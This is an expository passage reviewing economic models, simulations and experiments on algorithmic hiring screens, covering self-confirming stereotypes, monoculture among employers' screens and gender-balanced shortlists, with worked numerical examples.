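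One of Coate and Loury's examples uses a test with three possible results: pass, unclear and fail. With dollar amounts added, it works like this:

- Training costs between $0 and $10,000, spread evenly across workers and in the same way in both groups.
- The job is worth $7,000 to any worker who gets it.
- A trained hire brings the employer $20,000, and an untrained one costs it $30,000.
- Trained workers pass the test 70% of the time and otherwise get an unclear result. Untrained workers fail 80% of the time and otherwise get an unclear result.

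Employers hire everyone who passes the screen and, unless the law requires it, nobody who fails. Hiring people with unclear results is profitable only if at least 60% of them have trained.

| | Employers hire unclear results | Employers reject unclear results |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the job with training | 100% | 70% |
| Chance of the job without training | 20% | 0% |
| Value of training to a worker | $5,600 | $4,900 |
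| Share of the group that trains | 56% | 49% |
| Trained share among unclear results | 66% | 59% |
| Share of the group hired | 64.8% | 34.3% |

Both columns are equilibria. If employers are lenient, enough people train to justify leniency, and if employers are strict, too few do. The market can therefore settle with group A in the left column and group B in the right one, which gives B an impact ratio of 0.53 even though no employer is prejudiced or mistaken. An employer that gave B's unclear applicants the benefit of the doubt would lose about $480 on each of them. Its leniency would not change how many people train, because workers do not know which employer they will meet.

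In a prediction model fitted to this market's records, group membership would accurately predict skill, but only because employers act on that prediction. This complicates the argument that a screen should use every accurate predictor.

Coate and Loury point out that the simplest remedy is to make employers apply the same standard to both groups, which would give both the same reason to train. They set it aside because a regulator would have to see everything an employer bases its decision on. Software weakens this objection, since a regulator could inspect a screen's inputs and cut-off but not a hiring manager's impressions in an interview.

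### When a hiring requirement closes the gap

Coate and Loury instead study a requirement that employers hire the same share of each group. If group B makes up 5% of workers in the example, employers must raise B's selection rate from 34.3% to 64.8%. Accepting B applicants with unclear test results raises it to 59.2%. To close the remaining gap, employers can hire some B applicants who failed the test or turn away some A applicants with unclear results.

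Hiring an applicant who failed the screen costs an employer $30,000, while rejecting an A applicant with an unclear result costs about $2,800. But there are 19 A workers for every B worker, so an employer would have to reject 19 of these A applicants, at a total cost of about $53,000, to narrow the gap as much as one extra B hire does. Employers therefore hire about 14% of the B applicants who fail.

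This makes training less valuable to B workers, because they now have a better chance of getting the job without it. The share who train falls from 49% to 48%, employers have to accept more applicants who fail to meet the requirement, and training falls again. The process ends with 44% of B workers trained and employers hiring 21% of those who fail. The selection rates are equal, but the gap in training has grown from 7 percentage points to 12. Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. If the government lifted the requirement, employers would go back to rejecting B workers with unclear results, since accepting them is profitable only when at least half the group has trained.

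The result depends on B being a small minority, with A making up at least about 91% of workers. If A made up only 80%, turning away four unclear A applicants would cost about $11,000, less than the cost of hiring one B applicant who failed. Employers would therefore comply by turning away unclear A applicants. B workers who failed would have no chance of getting the job, and both groups would settle at 56% trained. The requirement could then end without any change in hiring.

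The requirement's effect also depends on how many people find training worthwhile. Suppose the job is worth only $2,500 to workers, and an employer gains three times as much from a trained hire as it loses on an untrained one. Without a requirement, the two equilibria have 20% and 17.5% of a group trained. Even if B is a tiny minority, employers have to hire only about 3% of its applicants who fail in order to comply. Hiring so few of them barely reduces B's incentive to train, and accepting applicants with unclear results increases it, so the share of B that trains rises to 19.4% and then to 20%.

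Coate and Loury prove more generally that the requirement must close the gap if, once workers have responded, a stricter standard always lowers the share of a group that employers hire. They suggest this is likely when the test reveals little about who has trained, or when the average worker would find training a poor investment even under the standard that rewards it most. A very accurate screen can therefore make a patronising outcome more harmful, but it also leaves fewer unclear cases and so less room for the self-confirming gap to arise.

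Coate and Loury also compare the hiring requirement with subsidies. Paying employers to hire from group B has the same drawback as the requirement, because employers respond by lowering their standard. Paying B workers who get the job raises their return to training, whatever the standard. In the first example, an extra $200 per successful worker would raise B's training rate to 50.4%, just enough for employers to start accepting unclear results. The rate would then rise to 57.6% and settle at 56% after the subsidy ended. Such a small subsidy works only because the example starts close to the tipping point. But if employers hire nobody from a group, a subsidy to its workers achieves nothing, and Coate and Loury conclude that only a hiring requirement could make progress.

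Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) tested the theory in a laboratory. Participants readily reproduced most features of the outcome in which the requirement ends the stereotype, but they did not behave as the theory predicted for the patronising outcome. This is some reason to doubt the pessimistic case, though a laboratory game cannot reproduce years of decisions about schooling. The closest field evidence comes from employers that stopped being subject to the US rules for federal contractors.

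### A temporary rule at the point of entry

In *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, Hu and Chen (2018) propose a requirement that applies only to people's first jobs. Their model has a temporary labour market, where careers start, and a permanent one, where they continue. Ability has the same distribution in both groups, but training costs more for members of the group with the worse reputation. A group's reputation is the share of its members who have recently done well in skilled work. The difference in training costs represents unequal access to schools, contacts and other resources.

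The model runs as follows:

1. Workers choose how much to invest in training, which makes them more likely to be qualified.
2. Employers in the temporary market see each worker's investment and group. They must hire the same share of each group, so they set a lower bar for the group whose training costs more.
3. Those hired choose high or low effort, and their work turns out well or badly. Effort is harder for unqualified workers.
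4. Workers move at random times to the permanent market, where employers look only at their individual records and keep those whose results are consistent with steady high effort.
5. The results feed into each group's reputation, which sets the cost of training for the next generation.

A lower bar can discourage training in Coate and Loury's model, but it does not here because employers can see who has invested in training. Nobody clears the bar by luck, and everyone hired must later meet the same standard in the permanent market. The requirement also brings in equally able people from both groups, so the groups perform differently only because different shares of them are qualified.

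Hu and Chen prove that the groups' reputations then converge, after which employers would hire equal shares without any requirement. The proof needs each round of the cycle to shrink the gap. Write p(H) for the chance of good work with high effort, and p(Q) and p(U) for the chance with low effort if a worker is qualified or unqualified. Let F(Q) and F(U) be the shares of qualified and unqualified workers who find high effort not worthwhile. Then

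gap in good work = [F(U) × (p(H) − p(U)) − F(Q) × (p(H) − p(Q))] × gap in the share qualified

If p(H), p(Q) and p(U) are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and F(Q) and F(U) are 0.4 and 0.8, the bracket equals 0.36, so a 10-point gap in qualifications produces a 3.6-point gap in good work. If that leads to a gap of no more than 3.6 points in the next generation's qualifications, the groups soon converge. Hu and Chen state that this second link never enlarges the gap, but they do not derive this claim from workers' choices. If each point of the performance gap instead led to a three-point gap in qualifications, the qualifications gap would grow from 10 points to 10.8 and then 11.7. Convergence therefore requires reputation to have only a moderate effect on training.

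*Fairness at Equilibrium in the Labor Market* (2017), the first version of the model, also claims that the new steady state leaves some people better off and nobody worse off than under either group-blind hiring or hiring that relies on beliefs about groups. It describes the conditions for this as weak. The 2018 version is more cautious and limits the claim to cases where employers in the permanent market still want more skilled workers and the wage is already at its maximum.

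These conditions are hard to meet. If the number of good jobs is fixed, hiring one more person from one group displaces someone else. In Hu and Chen's set-up, the wage falls as good workers become more common and approaches its maximum only when there are hardly any, so meeting the conditions also requires a range over which extra good workers do not reduce pay. A market with a severe skills shortage and a cap on pay might come close, but the example of 1,000 applicants for 100 jobs does not.

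Even then, the comparison leaves out some losses. Under group-blind hiring, some members of the better-placed group get a temporary job but never a permanent one. Hu and Chen count these workers as no worse off when the requirement shuts them out of temporary jobs, because they would not have reached the permanent market anyway, but they still lose the temporary wage. The comparison also covers only the final steady states, and Hu and Chen acknowledge that outcomes on the way there may not be fair by any definition. The model gives good support for the claim that a requirement at entry can become unnecessary, but much weaker support for the claim that it leaves no one worse off.

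### When employers share a more accurate screen

Employers also respond to one another. When many of them rely on the same or similar screens, which is called algorithmic monoculture, one flaw can spread across the market. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found that a shared algorithm can also lower the total quality of hires, even when it has no special flaw and is more accurate than each firm's own recruiter.

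In one model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm uses either its own recruiter's ranking or a ranking from a shared algorithm, and hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

In a simple example, one of three candidates is outstanding and the other two are equally good. A recruiter ranks the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The algorithm ranks that candidate first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%. Two recruiters make errors independently, but firms that use the algorithm get the same ranking.

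| Firm 1 uses | Firm 2 uses | Firm 1 hires the outstanding candidate | Firm 2 does | One of them does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Recruiter | 44% | 44% | 88% |
| Algorithm | Recruiter | 50.5% | 40.5% | 91% |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and both end up worse off than if they had kept their recruiters. This happens because the firm that hires second no longer makes an independent assessment. When one firm's recruiter overlooks the outstanding candidate, the other firm's recruiter evaluates her separately and picks her 70% of the time. If both firms use the algorithm and it fails to rank her first, the second firm has only that same ranking and hires her half the time. Sharing the algorithm would improve hiring overall if it ranked her first more than 76% of the time, because its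 accuracy would then outweigh the loss of a second assessment.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a trap exists when two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in either must be better on average than its second choice. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model of random rankings in which larger departures from the true order are less likely, and for three candidates whose scores contain normally distributed errors. They do not hold in Plackett–Luce, another standard model, where sharing a ranking has no effect on quality. With 15 candidates and errors that are more often extreme, a firm can even do better by using the same ranking as its rival.

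The losses in ordinary cases are small. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4% with two firms and three candidates. With three firms and four candidates, average quality is 0.551 under the shared algorithm and 0.552 under recruiters. They can construct far larger losses, but only by allowing some hires to cost more than they produce. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much value a hiring market of this general kind can lose, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to gravely threaten overall welfare in such markets.

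### How sharing changes who gets a job

With many firms, independent screens have a much larger advantage. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market in which applicants also choose among their offers. Every firm wants the applicants with the highest true value but sees only an estimate of that value, with random error. Each firm sets a cut-off that just fills its jobs. With a shared screen, an applicant gets a job if that one estimate is above the cut-off, whereas with independent screens any one of many estimates is enough. The cut-off is therefore higher with independent screens, which keeps the number of hires the same.

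The equations give the following results for 25 firms that together have jobs for half the applicants. Applicants' true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and errors are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. Every applicant applies to every firm, and applicants have no common favourite among the firms.

| Applicant's true value | Gets a job, shared screen | Gets favourite job, shared screen | Gets a job, independent screens | Gets favourite job, independent screens |
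|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 80% | over 99% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 62% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Hires have an average value of 0.67 with a shared screen and 0.75 with independent ones, which is almost the best possible. With only two firms, independent screens reach 0.70. The highest of an applicant's 25 estimates is a good guide to true value because the size of the errors is limited. Peng and Garg show that the same holds in large markets if large errors are rare enough, as with a normal distribution. If large errors are more common, a few lucky estimates can outweigh real differences between applicants.

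A shared screen leaves some very good applicants without work, but everyone it rates highly can choose among all the firms. An applicant with a value of 0.8 may reasonably prefer either system, depending on how much she fears unemployment.

Independent screens also favour people who send more applications. If everyone else applies to all 25 firms, an applicant with a value of 0.5 has a 62% chance of a job if she does the same, but only 4% if she applies to one. With a shared screen, her chance is 50% whether she applies to all 25 or only to her favourite. Independent screens may therefore disadvantage members of an under-represented group if they can't send as many applications, even when no screen is biased.

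Critics of monoculture worry most about systemic rejection, in which every employer turns away the same applicant. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, answer that, with a fixed number of jobs, a shared screen changes who misses out but not how many people do. Their simplest example has two firms and three candidates. If every ranking is equally likely, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of getting no job, whether or not the firms share a ranking.

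A shared algorithm could still shut out a whole group, but Hedden and Raghavan show that sharing can either raise or lower this risk. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the very bottom, sharing one guarantees that a group is shut out, whereas using several may not, because they may rank different groups last. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one cannot exclude an entire group, but the combined effect of several might. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when one ranking determines the results. A shared screen that combined many different algorithms could also do as well as or better than the same algorithms used separately, though Hedden and Raghavan are unsure that this is practical.

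Their main point is sound for jobs, but less so for interviews. Employers that screen with a fixed cut-off, as many pymetrics clients do, don't lower it when other employers have already hired the top candidates. When such employers share a screen, more people can end up without any interview, and some vacancies may stay open.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated this interview stage with real résumés. Twenty language models rated 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and people rated a quarter of the pairs for comparison. The models tended to deviate from the human ratings in the same direction. The correlation between these deviations was about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and higher for more accurate models. An employer that buys from a different vendor is therefore not guaranteed an independent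 judgement.

In their simulated market, up to 20 firms advertise the same job, and each interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If all the firms use the same model, 75% of applicants get no interview. If 20 firms each ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get none (0.75^20). When each firm picked one of the language models at random, the figure was still around 20%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of these rejections were errors. The firms don't change their cut-offs or compete for the people they interview, and workers don't retrain, so the simulation measures overlap between models more than how a labour market behaves.

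### A simulation that runs over many periods

*Modelling the long-term fairness dynamics of data-driven targeted help on job seekers* (Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues, 2023) uses an agent-based simulation, in which a computer follows many individuals as they interact under set rules. It models a public employment service that helps people find work, not an employer's screen. But whether a prediction model should use group membership when it has incomplete information about skills also matters for hiring.

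Each simulated job seeker has two skills and belongs to one of two equally large groups. The groups are equal in the first skill, but the privileged group is better on average in the second. Employers see both skills, and the chance of getting a job in each period rises with the average of the two. In some runs, employers also favour the privileged group directly. The employment service sees only the first skill. It uses past records to predict who will take a long time to find work, and updates its model as new records arrive. People predicted to find work sooner get brief help and return to the market in the next period. The others get longer training, which keeps them out of the market for five periods.

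Scher and colleagues compared a model that used group membership with one that did not, under four policies. The service helped everyone equally, only people with poor predicted prospects, only people with good ones, or everyone but with help half as effective for those it wrongly classed as having poor prospects. They ran each simulation ten times and measured fairness in three ways:

- the difference in average skill between the groups among current job seekers;
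- the share of people classed as having poor prospects who in fact had good ones, and whom the model would have classed correctly had they belonged to the other group;
- the difference between the groups in how reliably the model identified people with poor prospects.

When the model did not use group membership, the skill gap hardly changed, except in a biased labour market where only people with good prospects got help. The gap shrank there partly because the most skilled members of the privileged group found jobs quickly and left the pool, which lowered the average skill of those who remained. Measuring progress only among people who are still looking for work can therefore mislead.

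When the model used group membership, the gap shrank under all four policies but never closed, and it shrank least when help went only to people with good prospects. However, roughly 10–20% of the people classed as having poor prospects were classed that way only because of their group, and the share was about twice as high in the biased market. The third measure, which had slightly favoured the privileged group, now favoured the disadvantaged group. The model therefore directed more help to the disadvantaged group by misjudging some of its most capable members.

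An employer would use the same prediction to reject people rather than give them extra training, so the effect on the gap could easily reverse. Scher and colleagues also assume that there are enough jobs for everyone with sufficient skill and that help always raises skills. People in their simulation don't choose whether to train, so they can't be discouraged from training as workers can be in Coate and Loury's model.

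### Which assumptions could be measured

Coate and Loury's results depend on whether workers change their training in response to hiring standards. Researchers could compare enrolment in relevant courses before and after large local employers change their standards. Workers may respond only weakly where software makes the first decision, because they cannot respond to a cut-off they do not know about. The size of the minority among applicants, which decides the outcome in the first example, is much easier to observe than changes in training.

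To test Hu and Chen's model, researchers could use employers' records to check whether people hired under a lower entry standard later perform as well as their colleagues, and wage data to check whether extra skilled workers reduce pay. They would find it harder to establish how a group's reputation affects the cost of training for the next generation, because that effect takes many years to appear and other things change in the meantime.

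The effects of monoculture depend on how often different screens make the same errors. Researchers can put identical résumés through several products and compare the rankings, but they can't tell whether matching rejections are errors without knowing how the rejected applicants would have performed. Employers observe performance only for the people they hire (the selective labels problem). Data from applicant tracking systems could more easily show what employers do when too few applicants pass. A shared screen mainly changes who gets hired if employers respond by lowering the cut-off, but it also reduces the number of people hired if they leave jobs open.

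## Simulations of gender-balanced shortlists

Even an unbiased hiring manager can undo much of the balance in a gender-balanced shortlist if she uses the same criteria as the screen. In *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) prove this in a model and then simulate it with records from eight US technology firms.

Farajollahzadeh and colleagues study equal selection, a rule that puts the same number of men and women on the shortlist no matter how few women apply. Because US law forbids hiring quotas, many employers apply their diversity goals to interviews instead. The researchers write that 56% of S&P 500 companies reported such a policy for higher-level positions in 2023.

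### How agreement undoes the balance

The model has two stages. First, the screen scores every applicant and shortlists equal numbers of men and women, which requires a lower cut-off for women if fewer of them apply. Then the manager scores everyone on the shortlist herself and hires those above a single cut-off. Each applicant also has a true quality, which the firm learns only after hiring. The screen's score, the manager's score and true quality each follow a bell curve that is the same for men and women.

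Three correlations link these numbers. The first measures how well the screen's score predicts true quality, the second how well the manager's score predicts it, and the third, θ, how closely the two scores match. Women's share of the hires depends on θ but not on the other two, which affect only the quality of the hires.

In this example, the firm shortlists 50 men and 50 women from the earlier pool of 700 men and 300 women, then hires 20 people. The cut-offs are again 1.47 for men and 0.97 for women, so the average screening score is 1.91 for shortlisted men and 1.50 for shortlisted women. The manager's average score for each group is θ times its average screening score, so the gap of 0.41 in screening scores becomes 0.41 × θ in the manager's scores.

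| Correlation between screen and manager (θ) | Men's lead in the manager's average score | Women among 20 hires | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.43 | 0.18 | 8.7 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 7.0 | 35% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 6 | 30% |

If θ is 0, the manager values things that the screen does not measure, so the women's lower screening scores don't affect their chances of being hired. If θ is 1, she ranks applicants exactly as the screen does and hires the 14 men and 6 women with the highest scores. She would have hired the same 20 people from an ordinary shortlist, because the extra women all score below her cut-off. With these numbers, equal selection would make no difference unless she hired more than 71 of the 100.

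The general proof follows the same logic. A rise in θ most helps applicants with high screening scores, and the shortlisted men have higher scores because they faced a higher cut-off. *Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Constraints on Human Hiring Decisions* uses an earlier version of the model, in which the firm hires one person, and finds that the size of the applicant pool also matters.

The screen may also match the manager's judgment better for one sex than for the other. If the match is weaker for women, a woman's high screening score is weaker evidence that the manager will like her, and the manager hires fewer women. This happens with or without equal selection.

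Farajollahzadeh and colleagues reach a similar result with a different model. Two groups of equal size are equally good, but pre-interview information reveals more about the first group, while interviews reveal more about the second. When a firm can interview only some applicants, interviewing equal numbers from each group leads to fewer hires from the second. In some cases, the firm would choose to interview more people from the second group and still hire fewer. If only the most attractive employer adopts a balanced interview list, a less attractive one may also hire fewer people from the second group, because it faces more competition for them. In some examples, the second group then gets fewer jobs in total.

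Hiring in American football partly motivated the model. From 2015 to 2022, about a third of NFL teams' interviews for the jobs in question were with Black candidates, who got only 8 of the 56 jobs. The model shows how such a gap could arise without prejudice, but prejudice would produce the same pattern.

An employer can partly separate the two explanations by comparing shortlisted men and women with the same screening score. In Parasurama and Ipeirotis's basic model, an unbiased manager is equally likely to hire either. If the men are still hired more often, either the manager is biased, she has learned something the screen missed, or the screen matches her judgment less well for women.

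### Why a screen should differ from the manager

A closer match between the screen's and the manager's assessments also lowers the quality of hires if both stay as accurate as before, because the second assessment adds less information. Suppose each assessment correlates 0.5 with true quality, and the firm shortlists the top 10% of applicants and hires a fifth of them, with no gender requirement. If θ is 0, the hires average 1.58 standard deviations above the typical applicant in true quality. If θ is 1, they average 1.21, because the second assessment adds nothing.

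When choosing what to train a screen to predict, an employer should consider how closely the screen will match the hiring manager's judgment. A screen trained on managers' past decisions matches their judgment most closely, so equal selection helps least. A screen trained on job performance may be more accurate, but the employer doesn't control how closely it matches the manager's judgment. Parasurama and Ipeirotis suggest training on both, so that the screen predicts performance while relying less on what the manager already looks for.

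A lower correlation is useful only if the screen stays reasonably accurate. A screen that chose people at random would also have a θ of 0, but it would not improve the quality of hires.

### What the hiring records show

The records come from the eight firms' applicant tracking systems and cover about 799,000 outside applicants, 40% of them women, for 3,608 job postings. The average posting attracted 233 applicants. About 36 passed screening, 7 passed the first interview and 2 received offers.

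The simulation requires a score for each applicant, but the firms recorded only whether applicants passed each stage. To estimate these scores, Parasurama and Ipeirotis trained two language models on résumés and job descriptions. One predicted whether a recruiter would pass the applicant at screening, and the other whether the hiring manager would pass them at the first interview. The researchers ranked the applicants for each posting by these predicted chances and converted the ranks into scores on a bell curve.

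Managers had assessed only applicants who passed the screening, which is the selective labels problem again. To correct for it, the researchers gave extra weight to those who had looked unlikely to pass. This works only if every type of applicant had a real chance of passing.

The researchers tested both models on the tenth of the data they had set aside. Given two randomly chosen applicants, one who passed and one who failed, the screening model ranked the one who passed higher 83% of the time. The figure for the manager model was 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither model was more accurate for one sex than for the other.

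The average correlation between the two scores was 0.43. Parasurama and Ipeirotis calculated the effect of shortlisting equal numbers of women and men for postings with more male than female applicants. On average, women were 31% of applicants and would make up 50% of the shortlist and 41% of finalists, meaning those who pass the first interview.

| Type of job | Correlation between scores | Women among applicants | Women among finalists with equal selection |
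|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and accounting | 0.49 | 35% | 45% |
| Engineering and technical | 0.45 | 23% | 36% |
| Sales and marketing | 0.44 | 36% | 44% |
| Product and design | 0.44 | 33% | 43% |
| Customer service and account management | 0.44 | 38% | 47% |
| Business development and operations | 0.41 | 38% | 45% |
| Human resources | 0.40 | 41% | 46% |
| Legal and public relations | 0.35 | 35% | 44% |

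Parasurama and Ipeirotis attribute the differences between job types mainly to the correlation, which tends to be higher where a résumé shows the relevant skills. Finance has the highest correlation and legal work the lowest, yet in both, women go from 35% of applicants to about 45% of finalists. Engineering ends up with the smallest share of women mainly because it starts with the smallest, and its gain of 13 percentage points is the largest of any job type. If 23% of applicants in the worked example were women, reducing the correlation from 0.45 to 0.35 would raise their share of hires by only two or three points.

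A regression across 254 postings partly supports the theory. After controlling for the share of women among applicants, a higher correlation is associated with fewer women among finalists. But the fitted curve stops falling at a correlation of about 0.58 and then rises, whereas the model predicts a steeper fall at high correlations.

### How far to trust the 41%

The 41% is a model's prediction, since none of the firms' records show what happened after equal selection. It is women's share of the people who pass the first interview, whom the study labels "hired". Parasurama and Ipeirotis argue that this share would stay the same through later stages if those stages are unbiased. But by their own reasoning, an unbiased interviewer can reduce women's share if her judgments resemble the screen's, and this applies to later interviewers too. Women's share of offers could therefore be lower than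 41%.

The correlation of 0.43 could be too high, because the manager model uses only résumés, while a real manager also learns from the interview. Equal selection would then be more effective than it looks. Suppose the predicted manager score has a correlation of 0.5 with the manager's actual judgment, and the rest of that judgment is unrelated to the screen. The true correlation would be about 0.22, and women would make up 47% of hires in the worked example instead of 43%. Random errors in the manager model, however, make the measured correlation too low.

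The basic model also assumes that men and women are equally qualified, and the applicants' résumés are broadly consistent with this. Compared with men who applied for the same job, women had about half a year less experience but were slightly more likely to have a master's degree or to have attended a top-100 university. Their skills matched the job description about equally well. Equal selection would have less effect on hires if the women in a pool were weaker on average, and it would be less necessary if they were stronger.

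### Comparing seven screening rules

Parasurama and Ipeirotis next used the recovered scores to simulate hiring contests. In each contest, a screen shortlisted the applicants with the highest screening scores that a given rule allowed, and a manager chose those with the highest manager scores from the shortlist. The simulations did not assume that the manager was unbiased or that men and women had the same scores.

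Demographic parity, which gives men and women the same selection rate, produced fewer female hires than the baseline with no fairness rule. Recruiters at these firms had passed women about 1.3 percentage points more often than similar men, and the screening model had learned to do the same. (A note to the relevant table gives this difference in the wrong direction.) Parity removed women's small advantage. An employer that adopts demographic parity to increase diversity should therefore first check which group its screen favours.

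Two other rules equalised the screen's errors between men and women. One required equal overall error rates, and the other required equalized odds. An error meant disagreeing with the recruiter's actual decision, since the records don't show who could do the job. Both rules made little difference because the screening model was already about equally accurate for both sexes.

The remaining three rules required equal numbers of men and women. Plain equal selection took the top scorers of each sex. A second version also kept men's and women's average screening scores close together. Plain equal selection already shortlists the best-scoring women, so the screen can bring the averages closer only by passing over some of the best-scoring men.

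The third version, complementary equal selection, instead kept the average predicted manager scores of men and women close together. It produced the most diverse hires of the seven rules, though women still made up less than half of the people hired.

### How a complementary shortlist works

To build a complementary shortlist, an employer needs one model that predicts how good applicants are and another that predicts how the manager will rate them. It shortlists men and women who score well on the first model, chosen so that the men's average score on the second is similar to the women's. The rule therefore looks for women the manager will rate as highly as the men, although its name suggests that it looks for applicants she would overlook.

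In the worked example with θ at 0.43, the shortlisted men have an average manager score of 0.82 and the shortlisted women 0.64. The firm could close this gap by giving some weight to predicted manager scores when it chooses which women to shortlist. The women's average screening score would fall by only about 0.01, because many women near the cut-off have almost the same screening score but differ widely in how much the manager would like them. Women would then make up 9.7 of the 20 hires instead of 8.7.

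The simulation probably overstates how well the complementary rule would work in practice. It uses the same model to predict the manager's preferences when the screen builds the shortlist and to generate her decisions afterwards, so the screen predicts her preferences perfectly. A real employer could predict them only imperfectly.

The effect on the quality of hires is even less certain. The firms' records contain no measure of job performance, so Parasurama and Ipeirotis generated artificial quality scores. They tried correlations of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 between quality and each of the two scores, in all nine combinations. The complementary rule reduced the average quality of hires only slightly, particularly when both scores were poor predictors. This result fits the theory that small departures from a ranking lower quality only a little, but an employer cannot use it to predict how much worse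 or better its own hires would perform.

### LinkedIn's representative rankings

LinkedIn had already put a milder rule into use. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how the company re-ranks candidates in recruiters' search results. If 30% of the people who meet a recruiter's search criteria are women, the rule aims for 30% women throughout the ranking, rather than equal numbers of women and men.

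The algorithm fills the list from the top. With a target of 30%, it must include at least one woman in the first four places, two in the first seven and three in the first ten. Men have similar minimums, and both sexes have maximums. If one sex is about to fall below its minimum, the algorithm adds that sex's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise it adds the highest-scoring remaining candidate whose sex has not reached its maximum.

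For three weeks in 2018, LinkedIn showed re-ranked results to a random half of its recruiting product's users, who numbered in the hundreds of thousands. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. A list counted as representative only if neither sex fell below its minimum at any position. In the top 100 results, the less well represented sex had on average about 77% of its target share without re-ranking and 99% with it.

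Neither the number of messages that recruiters sent nor the number that candidates answered positively changed significantly. LinkedIn then adopted the re-ranking for all users. The test suggests that recruiters found the new results no less useful, but it does not show whether they contacted more women, and Geyik and colleagues report no data on hires.

### When people choose from a re-ranked list

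Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested how the same algorithm affects people's choices. They recruited 1,079 online workers to act as employers. Each participant saw three lists of seven men and three women and picked four from each, in order of preference. The lists used real profiles from TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help for small jobs. The jobs were moving assistance, event staffing and shopping.

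Some participants saw the candidates in TaskRabbit's own order, some in a random order, and some in a fair order that put women in second, fourth and sixth place. All ten candidates were visible on one page, so the ranking changed only their order. The table shows the percentage of choices that went to women.

| Job | First choice: TaskRabbit order | First choice: random order | First choice: fair order | All four choices: TaskRabbit order | All four choices: random order | All four choices: fair order |
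|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

The fair order greatly increased the number of women chosen first but had a much smaller effect on the number of women among all four choices. It would therefore matter most when an employer has one job to fill. The random order produced at least half of the gain in first choices, so much of the benefit came from dropping TaskRabbit's ranking.

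The effect also depended on how the women's records compared with the men's. The fair order helped women most when the records were similar but TaskRabbit had ranked the women lower. It helped less when the women had completed far fewer jobs than the men. When the women had the better records, participants already chose them at high rates, and the fair order made little consistent difference.

Participants were also less likely to choose women for moving than for event staffing, after controlling for candidates' records and positions. When Sühr and colleagues swapped the sexes on the profiles, making men the minority, men did best in moving. A fair ranking may therefore have little effect in male-dominated work because of bias, although Parasurama and Ipeirotis show that this could also happen without bias.

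These were small choices by online workers who would never meet the people they picked, so the experiment is better evidence that order and stereotypes affect choices than of how large those effects would be for a manager filling a permanent job.

### What happens if managers know about the rule

Parasurama and Ipeirotis assume that managers judge candidates the same way whether or not they know the shortlist has been balanced. They acknowledge that this may be wrong, citing psychological research in which affirmative action led people to think less of minority candidates, including those who had not benefited from it.

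Even an unprejudiced manager has a reason to hold shortlisted women to a higher standard. In the worked example with θ at 0.43, suppose the manager can't see the screening scores but knows that women faced a lower cut-off. If the screen is as accurate as she is and she cares only about quality, she will require women to score about a third of a standard deviation higher than men on her own assessment. She then hires about 6 women instead of 8.7, which almost cancels the effect of equal selection.

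If she instead gave women an extra boost of just 0.17 standard deviations, she would hire ten men and ten women. Estimates such as the 41% therefore depend heavily on managers not reacting to the rule.

The TaskRabbit experiment offers some evidence that people pursue their own ideas of balance. In a sample of 100 longer written answers, Sühr and colleagues found that about 12% described trying to balance men and women. Some participants favoured one sex for one job and the other sex for another job to make up for it. But 35% wanted to treat similar candidates alike regardless of sex, and in the full survey most participants said they had not considered gender. The instructions described the ranking as based partly on how likely candidates were to get hired and do the job well, so none of the participants were reacting to a known diversity rule.

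Managers at a real company did respond to a message about diversity. Harvard Kennedy School describes a field experiment by Arslan, Bohnet and colleagues, published in *Science* in January 2025, that tested a new kind of diversity training. In a video, senior leaders asked managers to consider the diversity of their teams before making decisions. According to Raconteur's *How behaviourally designed training leads to more diverse hiring*, women's chances of being hired rose by 31% and non-nationals' by 51%.

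The experiment tested a message, not a shortlist rule, so managers might respond differently if they learned that the screen used a lower cut-off for women. An employer that already balances its shortlists could test this by explaining the rule to a random half of its managers and comparing who each half hires.

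## Simulations of screens that explore unfamiliar applicants

A shortlist rule increases diversity by requiring a particular mix of applicants. A screen with no diversity goal might also increase it by giving extra credit to applicants whose prospects are hard to predict. The firm would learn from interviewing them, and many would come from groups it has rarely interviewed. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) simulated such a screen using a large US company's records. They estimate that it would have more than doubled both the share of interviews going to Black and Hispanic applicants and the share leading to a hire.

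### Hiring as a bandit problem

Computer scientists call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and learns about each only by playing it. Exploitation means playing the machine that has paid best so far, and exploration means trying one that might turn out better. A gambler who only exploits can keep playing a mediocre machine because the best one happened to pay badly at first.

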